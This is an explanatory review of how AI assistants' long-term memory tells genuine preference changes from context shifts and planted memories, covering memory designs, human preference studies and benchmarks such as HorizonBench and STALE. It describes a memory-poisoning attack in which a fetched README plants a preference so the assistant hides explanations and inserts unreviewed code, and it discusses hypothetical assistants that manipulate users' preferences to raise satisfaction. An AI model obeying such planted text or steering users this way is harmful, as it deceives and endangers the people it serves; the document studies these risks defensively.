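# Telling genuine preference change from context shifts and planted memories in long-running AI assistants

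## What does an assistant decide when it updates its memory of a user?

Many AI assistants now keep a memory of their user, which is a store of short notes (the user's job, their projects, how they like answers written) carried from one conversation into the next, sometimes for years. An assistant that runs for months will keep coming across statements that contradict its notes, because people change, joke, make exceptions and paste in text that someone else wrote. The user may have changed for good, which researchers call a genuine change or preference drift. The user may want something different only for now, or only in one setting, which is a context shift. Or someone else may have inserted a false claim about the user into the assistant's memory. This is called memory poisoning, and the false claim is a planted memory. Most research that addresses these possibilities together dates from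 2026, and much of it uses simulated users.

### How the memory works

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, retains nothing between conversations by itself. It processes only the text it is given, and a separate memory system adds selected old information to that text.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. After each exchange, a language model reads the new pair of messages, a summary of the conversation and the previous ten messages, and writes down any facts that seem worth keeping, such as that the user is vegetarian. For each fact, the system looks up the ten stored notes closest in meaning. A language model compares the fact with these notes and picks one of four operations: add the fact as a new note, update an existing note with extra detail, delete a note that the fact contradicts, or do nothing. When the user asks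 for dinner ideas weeks later, the system finds notes related to the question and gives both to the model, which suggests something without meat.

Commercial products differ in when and how they update memory. ChatGPT's first memory system, from 2024, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of its 2026 system, describes a background process that reads many past chats and keeps rewriting a description of the user. Claude saves notes by topic during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

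Users can ask an assistant to remember something, but they seldom do, so the software usually decides what to save. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from the donated histories of 80 ChatGPT users and found that only 4% came from an explicit request. They detected requests by searching for words like "remember" and "store", so they may have missed a few. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that over 95% of memories were saved automatically. The notes are mostly faithful, with 84% of the entries that Dash and colleagues read resting directly on what the user had said.

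An assistant's memory can also draw on material that doesn't come from the user. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT can use to personalize its answers, and most of the text in anyone's inbox is written by other people.

### A contradiction in week six

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026), a paper on a memory system of the same name, gives an example of the difficulty. An assistant has recorded that its user likes detailed technical explanations. In week six, the text that the assistant is working on contains a new statement that the user now wants short summaries with no code.

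A request for shorter answers could have several explanations. The user may have moved into management and no longer read code. They may be in the same engineering job and want brevity for stand-ups (short meetings in which software teams report progress) but full depth for design reviews. They may have been sarcastic after an answer that was too long. Or the user may never have written the request. An attacker may have planted it in a README, the file that introduces a software project, which the assistant fetched during a task. The attacker's aim would be to make the assistant stop explaining itself and start pasting in code that nobody has reviewed.

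The README trick is a case of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model is only supposed to process, and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers may never be able to prevent this fully, because a language model handles everything it reads as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

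Hossain and colleagues hold that all four explanations produce the same evidence within a single turn. For the README that seems slightly too strong, since an assistant can log the source of each piece of text, meaning the channel by which it arrived, and a fetched file arrives by a different channel from the user's own message. But if the user copies a passage of the README into the chat to ask about it, the attacker's sentence becomes a laundered claim: it arrives as the user's own text, and the log can't distinguish it from something the user wrote.

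### The user state and its three timescales

The assistant's notes are supposed to match the user state, which is what the user wants at a given moment. The assistant never sees this state directly. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) treat each message as partial and noisy evidence about it, and stress that it can change without anyone contradicting an old note. For example, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Another, who has told the assistant about cycling to work every day, reports a broken leg without mentioning the bicycle. An assistant that relies on matching words will still plan next week's bike commute.

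So an assistant can at best have a belief, in the technical sense of a probability for each possible user state given everything it has observed. In week six, a sensible belief might assign most of the probability to the stand-up explanation, some to the new job, and a little to sarcasm and to the README.

Hossain and colleagues divide the state at time *t* into three parts, written (*v*, *c*ₜ, *g*ₜ), according to how fast each part moves:

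- Stable values, *v*, change over months if they change at all. A general liking for technical depth belongs here.
- Contextual preferences, *c*ₜ, are tied to a domain or a project, like brevity in stand-ups.
- Session goals, *g*ₜ, last for one sitting. A user who is about to board a plane wants the one-line version today.

The trouble is that "keep it short, no code" could express any of the three, and the wording often won't settle which.

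Deployed assistants have mistaken temporary facts for lasting ones. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory condensed passing mentions of symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. A language model did the classifying in their audit, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution. OpenAI describes a more harmless case from its own older systems, in which a traveller who asked for a dinner tip in Singapore kept getting recommendations for Singapore after flying home. An assistant could also make the opposite mistake. If it deleted the note about cycling when the user broke a leg, it would have lost something true once the leg healed.

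### Six possible actions

Mem0 chooses among four operations. Hossain and colleagues give their system six actions for dealing with an incoming claim:

- Keep the stored preference as it is.
- Add a new preference.
- Narrow the scope of the stored preference, that is, the situations in which it applies.
- Revise the stored preference outright.
- Quarantine the claim, which means storing it where it cannot affect any answer until later evidence confirms it.
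- Ask the user a clarifying question.

If the user really has become a manager, the assistant should revise the old note. If the request applies only to stand-ups, the assistant should record it for stand-ups and keep detailed explanations as the default elsewhere. If the user was being sarcastic, it should keep the old note and add nothing.

The README case is harder because the assistant will rarely know that the sentence was planted. If it did, it could discard the sentence. Quarantine suits a suspect claim because a mistake does little harm. A user who has truly changed will show it again in later requests and complaints, and the assistant can then move the claim into ordinary memory. If nothing confirms a planted claim, it eventually expires.

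Adding is for new information, such as the user's first mention of a programming language. None of the four explanations applies, because each involves a conflict with something already stored. Asking is for when the assistant's belief is spread too evenly across the explanations to act on. The question "Short answers from now on, or just for stand-ups?" would interrupt the user once, but the answer would show whether the preference came with the new job or applies only to meetings. A user who had never asked for short answers would presumably object.

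Without the two extra options for storing a claim, a system with Mem0's four operations can respond to the stand-up remark by deleting the note about detail or by adding a second note beside it. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with both approaches. Adding a note leaves two contradictory notes with nothing to mark which is current, and makes a one-off instruction look like a standing preference. Overwriting removes the contradiction, but makes it harder to tell a preference that has changed from one that the user has merely withdrawn. The HabitusMem system attaches to every claim its evidence, its scope and a status (active, superseded or retracted). It can therefore record the exact quantity of oat milk ordered for one delivery without recording a general preference for oat milk.

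Deletion also makes a wrong guess hard to correct. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) criticizes Mem0 for keeping no history of the old value after it updates or deletes a note. A variant of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph avoids this by marking outdated relationships as invalid and leaving them in place.

Commercial assistants already offer a coarse way to scope memory, by project. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project and does not use it in other projects, and ChatGPT has a project-only memory setting. This works when a context matches a single project, but a context such as a daily stand-up usually spans several.

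In the simulated conversations that Hossain and colleagues used for training, the right action was to keep in 28% of labelled cases, quarantine in 21%, add in 17%, revise in 14%, narrow the scope in 12% and ask in 8%. The researchers designed that mix, so it doesn't show how often each action is right in ordinary use. But a system that responded to every contradiction by revising would have been wrong in most of these cases.

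Human judges also find the choice hard. Three annotators labelled 720 of the simulated events. Their agreement was 0.78 on whether a claim was authentic and 0.67 on which of the six actions to take, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So some of the difficulty would remain even for an assistant that could tell who wrote what as reliably as people can.

### Two kinds of error

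The false acceptance rate is the share of planted claims that the assistant stores as if they were the user's own preferences. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine preference changes that it refuses or ignores.

An assistant that accepts every update never rejects a genuine change, so the new manager gets short summaries from the first request. But it also accepts every planted claim, so its false acceptance rate is 100%. An assistant that accepts nothing new rejects every planted claim, so the README cannot alter its memory, but it also rejects every genuine change, so the manager keeps getting code samples.

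If an assistant ignores the evidence and accepts each claim with probability *p*, its false acceptance rate is *p* and its false rejection rate is 1 − *p*, so the two add up to 1 whatever *p* is. Only evidence that distinguishes planted claims from genuine ones can lower that sum. If the assistant uses such evidence to score how likely each claim is to be genuine, and accepts those above a threshold, it still has to trade one error against the other. Lowering the threshold lets in more genuine changes that looked doubtful, along with planted claims that looked equally doubtful, and raising it shuts out more of both. To reduce one error rate without increasing the other, the assistant needs a score that better separates genuine claims from planted ones.

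Measured results show the same pattern. On simulated test conversations containing 132 genuine changes and 192 attempts at planting, Hossain and colleagues compared several simple policies:

| Policy | Genuine changes that the answers followed | Planting attempts that altered an answer |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of the user | 0% | 0% |
| Favour the most recent statement | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Accept only what arrives through the user's own messages | 74.1% | 20.0% |

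Moving from the second policy to the third reduces poisoning by 31.6 percentage points and legitimate adaptation by 11.6 points. These figures count effects on answers, so they understate how much false material was stored. Under the policy that favours recent statements, 69.0% of planted claims became available for retrieval. Because language models wrote the test conversations, the figures are more useful for ranking policies than for predicting what would happen to real people.

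Some mistakes belong to neither category. The policy that favours recent statements also stored 41.2% of harmless remarks that should have changed nothing, such as sarcasm and typing errors. An assistant that switches to short answers everywhere after the stand-up request makes another such mistake, because the user made that request and meant it.

Which of the two main errors is worse depends on the preference at stake, but users can notice one more easily than the other. A manager who keeps getting pages of code will complain, which gives the assistant new evidence. The planted preference in the README hides the explanations and the code from the user, who would have the best chance of noticing that something is wrong by seeing them.

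## How often do people's preferences really change?

How readily an assistant should believe that a user's preferences have changed depends partly on how often people's preferences do change. Psychologists have followed broad personality traits over years, but they have seldom tracked the small everyday preferences that an assistant stores. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tracked them for 13 weeks. Its main aim was to create a benchmark (a standard test) of whether language models keep up with simulated users whose preferences change. It surveyed real people so that the simulated users' preferences would change at a plausible rate.

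### A survey around planned events

The 160 participants each completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart. In each survey, they rated the same 52 preferences on a seven-point scale. Some preferences were concrete, such as liking spicy food or crowded places, and others concerned values, such as seeking recognition or making personal sacrifices to help others.

At each survey, participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, and they listed and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. At the following survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six again. The regular and event-linked ratings total 83,024.

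Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had all six ratings both before and after, 17.5% met that standard (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9%). Even in these events, an average of only 2.6 of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Those ratings moved by 3.64 points on average, more than half the length of the scale.

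The result depends heavily on the three-point standard:

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events that changed preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Li and colleagues chose three points to capture large changes, because their simulator changes a preference by replacing it with a clearly different one. The requirement of two to five ratings also matches the simulator, which changes preferences in groups of that size. An event that changed only one preference, or all six, therefore doesn't count.

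### What the 17.5% leaves out

Some of the movement is probably noise, since people often give slightly different answers when they rate the same thing twice. Fortnights in which the planned event fell through could help estimate that noise. Participants reported cancelled and postponed events, but Li and colleagues left these out of the 17.5% figure, so it includes an unknown share of ratings that would have moved anyway. The figure may also be inflated because participants picked preferences they thought the event might affect.

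Participants could mention significant events other than the experience they had planned, but the estimate doesn't count them. It therefore leaves out events that people rarely plan, such as a layoff, an illness or a death in the family, which may well change more than a planned experience does. It also misses slow change without any event. If someone's liking for crowds faded by half a point every two weeks, no two consecutive surveys would show a three-point move, although the total over the whole study would be three points.

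The 17.5% figure also mixes genuine preference changes with context shifts, because it compares only two surveys and so can't show whether a change lasted. Someone who rates crowds low just after an exhausting festival counts the same as someone who has permanently stopped liking them. Participants kept rating the earlier preferences in later surveys, so that data could help separate the two.

The participants were also unusual. Of the 160, 159 were between 18 and 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. An assistant could still use the figure as a rough starting probability for the period after a notable event, but not for an ordinary week.

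### Why an unchanged person gives different answers

A user can make two contradictory statements even when nothing about the user has changed. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that how they are asked affects their answer.

Slovic and Lichtenstein offered pairs of bets to people in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average. When participants had to choose, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet.

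Slovic attributes the reversal to how people arrive at each answer. When setting a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, but when choosing directly, they give more weight to the odds. Economists repeatedly tried to make the effect disappear, and eventually succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A chat with an assistant doesn't provide those conditions.

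Something similar could happen with an assistant, though the evidence about gambles supports this only by analogy. A user might select "detailed" in a settings menu and then pick the shorter answer whenever the assistant offers two side by side. An assistant that treated each choice as a correction of the setting would wrongly record a change in preference.

Preferences can also shift while someone is making a decision, then shift back. In experiments Simon (2008) ran with colleagues, such shifts had faded after a week in one case and within 15 minutes in another. A user choosing a laptop may sincerely say that only battery life matters, and no longer think so the following week.

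The personality psychologist William Fleeson made a related point about behaviour in 2001, when he proposed that a trait is a distribution of momentary states. A talkative person is sometimes quiet, but less often than other people are. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) gives the example of someone who is formal in a meeting with colleagues and jokes with friends over dinner.

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the variation in what people write is within the same person rather than between people. They took three posts, each from a different forum, from each of 1,667 Reddit users and used a language model to score the posts on 26 scales covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Between 72 and 74% of the variance was between posts by the same user, and the remaining 26 to 28% was between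 users.

That split is less informative than it looks. Harry and Feng point out that it does not remove measurement noise, so every scoring error counts as variation within the person. The error seems to have been large, since the two methods of extracting scores had an average correlation of only 0.06 on the same scale. Harry and colleagues also acknowledge that averages over three posts contain sampling error, which inflates the share between persons. Without a correction for this, pure noise would give a between-person share of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%, because an average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single score. The reported shares for individual scales run from 25 to 31%.

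Comparing forums gives better evidence that the setting matters. Both methods scored posts in a personal finance forum higher on valuing security and achievement than posts in a general one. Even this difference partly reflects the topic, since anyone writing about savings will sound concerned with security. The study supports the general idea that people present themselves differently in different places, but the 74% is not the chance that a contradictory statement is only a context shift.

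### Four shapes of change

Hossain and colleagues built four shapes of change into their simulated conversations:

- An abrupt change replaces the old preference after a single event. One simulated user in HorizonBench likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct frameworks.
- A gradual change unfolds over three to five pieces of evidence, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Someone learning to program might ask for an explanation of every line, later only of the hard parts, and eventually just for the code.
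- A recurring change goes back and forth between two preferences. An accountant might want very brief answers every tax season and fuller ones for the rest of the year.
- A switch between settings involves two preferences that are valid at the same time. A parent might want mild recipes for family dinners and very hot ones for lunches alone.

Hossain and colleagues label all four as genuine drift, because in each case the user really wants what the new statement describes. But only the chief executive and the programmer have given up their old preferences. The accountant and the parent will need theirs again, so their cases are context shifts.

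A survey like HorizonBench's can't easily separate these patterns. Comparing two ratings taken two weeks apart would detect the chief executive's change and probably miss the programmer's. It could count the accountant's twice, when tax season begins and when it ends.

### What makes a change genuine?

Hossain and colleagues need a strict definition, because their system has to learn from examples that someone has already labelled as legitimate updates or attacks. They set four conditions for a legitimate update:

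- What the user wants has genuinely changed.
- The change concerns the part of the user state that the stored note describes.
- The user expresses the change now or confirms it later.
- An ideal memory with full knowledge of the user would add, revise or narrow a preference in response.

Sarcasm and typing errors fail the first condition, and a change that the user keeps private fails the third. The definition is broader than "genuine change" if that means lasting change, because a new goal for a single session can meet all four conditions.

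The definition depends mostly on its first condition, which already contains the word "genuinely". In practice, the user's confirmation often has to settle whether a change is genuine. Asking the user therefore looks reliable partly because the definition relies on what the user confirms. Hossain and colleagues admit that this makes part of their argument for clarifying questions circular.

The chief executive wants direct frameworks from the day of her promotion, but at first she only mentions the new job. Under the third condition of the definition, there is no legitimate update until she expresses or confirms the new preference. That rule is sensible for judging claims that arrive in a conversation, but less suitable for measuring good service, since a perceptive human assistant might have adapted as soon as she mentioned the promotion. Current models often fail to do this.

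None of the conditions concerns what caused the change, which seems right for most changes. If a user has stopped eating meat, the assistant should suggest vegetarian meals whether the reason was a documentary, a doctor or a new partner. Ignoring the cause is harder to accept when the assistant itself caused the change.

### When the assistant caused the change

Suppose the planted request in the README succeeds, and the assistant gives its user short answers with no explanations for three months. The user gets used to them and stops wanting to know how the code works. When the assistant finally asks, the user sincerely confirms that they prefer short answers. That claim was false when the attacker planted it, but it became true because the assistant acted on it, and it now meets all four conditions.

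*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the general problem. In its opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. In a second version, developers have trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a diet that might have horrified her at the start.

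One mathematical model represents a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as a cognitive state, θ. Each state has its own reward function, *R*_θ, which scores the assistant's actions. Those actions can change θ, so the same action may score badly under the preferences a person had before it and well under the ones they have after it. The model does not determine which score should count.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If the system scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, the first scores −100 because he doesn't want it, and each later one scores +100 because by then he does. Three exposures add up to +100, so converting him becomes the best policy. Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him in this case. But if he were a conspiracy theorist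 at the start, the best policy would be to keep him one, even if he later wanted to stop being one.

The two ways of scoring Bob resemble two simple memory policies. An assistant that always adopts the latest preference would accept any preference it had talked the user into, while one that always keeps the oldest one would hold users to views they have outgrown. The comparison is limited because a memory system doesn't by itself try to change anyone. The incentive to do so arises when training rewards the assistant for satisfying the user over many conversations.

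One possible remedy is to include the cause in the definition. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone's preferences if they evolve differently from how they would have evolved had the system done nothing. An assistant could then accept only changes that would have happened without its influence. But nobody can observe what a particular user would have wanted without the assistant, and the rule would also reject some good changes. The programmer who no longer needs explanations may have learned from the assistant's good explanations, and it would be absurd for the assistant to keep explaining every line for that reason. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, where beneficial influence may be the main reason to use the system.

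Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI system whose user can change, and find problems with all of them. Some reward influence that people may not want. Others are so cautious that they rule out almost any useful action. One of these permits a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The researchers suspect that no definitive standard exists, but note that people usually manage to help each other acceptably without one. Their examples are constructed, so they show what an assistant could have an incentive to do, but not how often real assistants change their users.

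A narrower safeguard is to stop the assistant from treating its own words as evidence about the user. When Hossain and colleagues replayed the conversation histories of 40 real participants, they counted only content from the user as evidence of a preference. Under such a rule, an assistant that suggests shorter answers in March can't record that suggestion in April as the user's wish. The rule stops helping once the user adopts the suggestion, because the user's own messages will then express it.

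## Do current models notice that a preference has changed?

Current models mostly fail to notice that a preference has changed, at least when the user never states the change outright. Two 2026 benchmarks, HorizonBench and STALE, test this with simulated users. In the main results of each, the best model answered only a little over half of the questions correctly, though some newer models do better. Models often answer from the old preference even when the relevant message is in their input, so giving them the right evidence helps less than one might expect.

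### How HorizonBench works

Real chat logs don't record when a preference changed or why, so researchers can't use them to score a model's guesses. Li and colleagues instead used software to set what a simulated user wants on each date, then had language models write six months of conversation to match. They therefore know which preference is current at every point. The 360 simulated users each have a history of about 4,300 messages, roughly as long as a 400-page book.

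Each life event in a history has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate that Li and colleagues based on their human survey. The user mentions the event in a short conversation but doesn't say what they now want. Later conversations may show the new preference in passing, but in some histories the event is the only clue.

In one HorizonBench example, a user tells her assistant that she likes Socratic discussion, in which it answers with probing questions. She later becomes a chief executive and comes to prefer direct frameworks, but she mentions the job and not the new preference. She then asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model under test receives her whole history and five possible replies, and has to pick the one that suits her best. The correct reply gives her a direct framework. The Socratic reply is counted as wrong because it matches her old preference,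 and the other three follow styles she has never asked for.

The benchmark has 4,245 such questions, and the preference has changed in 59% of them. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% would fall on the outdated one. A higher share suggests that the model has retained the old preference but failed to detect that it no longer holds.

### How 25 models scored

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. The average was 26.3%, and ten of the 25 models, including GPT-5 at 13.5%, scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

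Scores below chance follow from how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the full history, and kept it only if all five got it wrong. Suppose a user wants encouragement before a debate, and a warm, sympathetic reply seems natural. If that reply is correct, at least one of the five models will probably pick it, and the filter removes the question. If the user prefers a numbered plan, all five may well miss it, and the question stays. The natural-looking reply therefore tends to be wrong in the remaining questions, so a model that ignores the history and picks that reply will do worse than random guessing.

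Of the 45,006 candidates, 9.4% passed the filter. On a separate set, where three of the five models had to fail, the average score was 11.9 points higher and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The absolute scores therefore depend heavily on the filter, and comparisons between kinds of question are more informative.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2). For all 25, the outdated reply also made up a larger share of wrong answers (29.2% on average) than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

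Neither effect is large, and the second is uneven across the three sets of questions, each based on the histories of 120 users written by a different language model. The outdated reply made up 38.2% of errors on the set from OpenAI's o3, but only 25.7% and 24.6% on the other two, which is about what we would expect if errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies. The accuracy gap between changed and unchanged preferences is steadier, at 2.5 to 2.9 points in all three sets. But the tested models averaged only 27.9% on preferences that had never changed, so most of their errors on HorizonBench must have some other cause, such as failing to find the preference in a long history or to recognize which reply fits it.

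The length of the history alone doesn't explain why models choose the outdated reply. Li and colleagues also built shorter histories, in which the user had last expressed the preference no more than two weeks before the question. With these histories, the gap grew to 5.7 points, and the outdated reply made up 47.7% of errors.

Repeating the new preference more often than the old one didn't reliably help either. About two-thirds of the histories did this. In the histories that o3 wrote, models averaged 20.8% when the new preference came up more often and 34.4% when the old one did. Models also did worse on the histories from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the new preference was more frequent, but slightly better on those from Gemini 3 Flash.

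### Newer models, and a change stated outright

All 25 models are at least a generation old by now. Li and colleagues also gave 200 questions about changed preferences to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and varied what the models could read:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
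| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

The relevant conversations were those that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any that expressed the new preference. Using only these cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 5,300. The models' scores didn't rise, as they should have if the models had merely been losing the evidence in a long history. But when the researchers added a sentence in which the user states their new preference, GPT-6 Astra gained 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon gained 11. The models seem to fail to infer the new preference from the event.

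That conclusion is firmer for GPT-6 Astra. As a control, Li and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox. It made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra, but Gemini 4 Argon gained 4.6 points from it, so some of the 11 points may have nothing to do with what the added sentence said.

GPT-6 Astra also got half of the questions wrong after the user had stated the change. This may be partly because the replies don't always express a preference clearly. When the two models each labeled the preference in individual replies, their labels matched the benchmark's about 82% of the time.

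### Why retrieval and Mem0 don't help

To imitate an assistant that works from retrieved text, Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten messages, chosen by shared words, by closeness in meaning (using two different systems), or by recency. On questions about changed preferences, all four methods lowered the accuracy of all five models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. The outdated reply also accounted for a larger share of errors, 37 to 47%.

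Retrieval selects text that resembles the question, but a question about being respected or liked doesn't resemble a message about a new job. The word-matching method found the conversation with the life event for 18.5% of questions, below the 22.1% expected from picking the same number of messages at random.

Similarity search can return an outdated fact even when the text plainly states both the old fact and the new one. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that this happened 53% of the time. Both versions name the same thing and match the question about equally well, so small differences in wording decide which one ranks first.

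Mem0, which builds its notes before any question arrives, made little difference. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0's notes and 19.3% with the full history. This is weak evidence against Mem0 because both scores are at chance level, and GPT-4.1 was one of the five models used to filter the questions, so it had already failed every question once.

In a second, more informative test of note-taking, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read only the relevant conversations, wrote up to 400 words of notes, and answered from those notes. They were told to record any preference that had changed and why. GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% from its notes, compared with 27.0% when it read the conversations directly, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 42.0%, compared with 58.0%. The notes left out useful evidence even though the models had been told what to look for.

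### STALE: recognizing a change and acting on it

HorizonBench scores a single choice between replies. STALE, by Chao and colleagues, separately tests whether a model recognizes that something has changed and whether it acts accordingly. Each of the 400 scenarios contains two user messages, the second of which makes the first out of date without contradicting it. The rest of the history, up to 150,000 tokens, is unrelated chat. Language models drafted the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them.

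Half of the conflicts are direct, meaning that both messages concern the same fact, as with the user who moved from Seattle to Portland. The other half are knock-on conflicts, in which a change to one thing undermines a belief about another, as when the daily cyclist breaks a leg. For each scenario, the model gets three questions in separate calls:

- A plain question is whether the user still commutes by bike.
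- A loaded question takes the old fact for granted: since the user rides every day, can the assistant draw up a maintenance plan? To pass, the model has to reject the premise.
- An open request mentions neither fact. The user wants a commute plan for this week, and the plan has to allow for the broken leg.

A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders 95.8% of the time. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for direct conflicts and the second for knock-on conflicts.

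| System | Plain question | Loaded question | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% / 3.5% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 22.0% / 6.5% | 8.3% |

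Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of any existing model or memory system. It almost always recognized a direct conflict when the question was plain, but when the question relied on the outdated fact, it accepted the mistake in 70% of cases. Users often ask such questions unintentionally, because they may forget what they once told the assistant and base a request on outdated information.

LightMem is a memory system like Mem0, and both ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that scored 8.7% without a memory system. LightMem was the only one of five existing memory systems that clearly improved on that score, so Chao and colleagues examined why it still failed so often. It retrieved the newer message for 67.8% of the open requests, but the answer was still wrong in 78.6% of those cases. When it retrieved the newer message for loaded questions, the answer was wrong 99.0% of the time.

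Much of the problem arose earlier, when LightMem stored the new message. It retrieved three notes for comparison, and the old note was among them in 60.5% of cases. It flagged only 3.3% of those old notes for an update, so both versions stayed in memory with equal standing and the model had to choose between them when answering. Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMEM, resolves such conflicts when it stores a message and scored 68.0% with the same small model.

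Models that read the whole history also seem not to deal with a conflict between older and newer preferences until the question arrives. Chao and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of its input, in two Qwen models. They found little attention from the newer conversation back to the older one. On open requests, the models tended to answer correctly when attention from the question to the newer conversation was relatively high. The samples had at most 20 cases per group, and the link is only a correlation.

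### Later results on STALE

In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5 answering from retrieved excerpts. It scored 39.5% overall. Loaded questions were again the hardest, at 21.5% for direct conflicts and 12.5% for knock-on conflicts, compared with 63.5% and 49.0% for open requests.

Sun and He then added a check on each draft answer before the user would see it. Listing the draft's assumptions about the user and looking for outdated ones works when the assumptions are in the text. GPT-5.5 found the outdated assumption in all of the drafts answering loaded questions, but in only 38% of those answering open requests. A commute plan along the river path, for example, can depend on cycling without saying that the user cycles. So they also had the check start from memory, listing what has changed about the user and then testing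 whether the draft fits the current facts. This raised the overall score to 73.6%, with 80.5% and 62.0% on loaded questions.

The check adds about five seconds to an answer. It also rewrote 80% of answers when there was no conflict, mostly by adding a confirmation question. A version that repaired only clear errors rewrote 3% of those answers and still scored 72.3%.

Sun and He tried the same approach on 120 HorizonBench questions, using a memory that stated each changed preference's old and new values. As with GPT-6 Astra, having the change in writing was not enough. Only 30.8% of the first drafts followed the current preference, and the check raised this to 45.8%.

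The highest scores come from a modified test. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recast the knock-on conflicts from STALE as an AI agent's return to a team whose plans had changed in its absence. Its method checks which of the agent's old memories still hold before the agent resumes work. With Gemini 3 Flash, the method scored 88.8%, against 70.3% for the best of five simpler methods. It scored 52.3% with Qwen3.5, against 30.0% for the best simpler method, and 54.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, against 26.9%. These scores can't be compared with Chao and colleagues' own because the setting is different, but they show that the choice of model still matters a great deal. On another benchmark, where new information explicitly replaced the old, the method brought no consistent gain because ordinary memory systems already did about as well.

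### Preferences that change more than once

Each scenario in STALE has one change. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced PersonaMem-Evo, a benchmark that follows preferences through several changes. One simulated user likes intense hiking, avoids it after an injury, and takes up light trail walks after recovering. The benchmark's 505 four-option questions cover ten simulated users, whose histories typically run to about 600 messages each.

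Eight models, all using a memory system called A-Mem, averaged 47.3% accuracy, where chance is 25%. Kimi K2.6 scored highest at 51.5% and GPT-5.5 lowest at 40.0%. Accuracy was lowest, at 29.5%, on questions where two preferences compete and the model has to decide which applies. On questions about how a preference had developed, accuracy was 46.6%, although A-Mem had stored all the necessary evidence for 92.2% of them, so here too most failures happened with the evidence already in memory. The results cover only ten users, which is too few for fine comparisons between models.

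*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) covers opinions as well as preferences. Its 2,400 histories deal with health, politics, personal values and products. Human annotators scored the user's stance after every session, and the model has to estimate that stance. The tested models date from 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but unlike the other benchmarks, this one is meant to measure whether a model follows real changes without also seeing changes where there are none.

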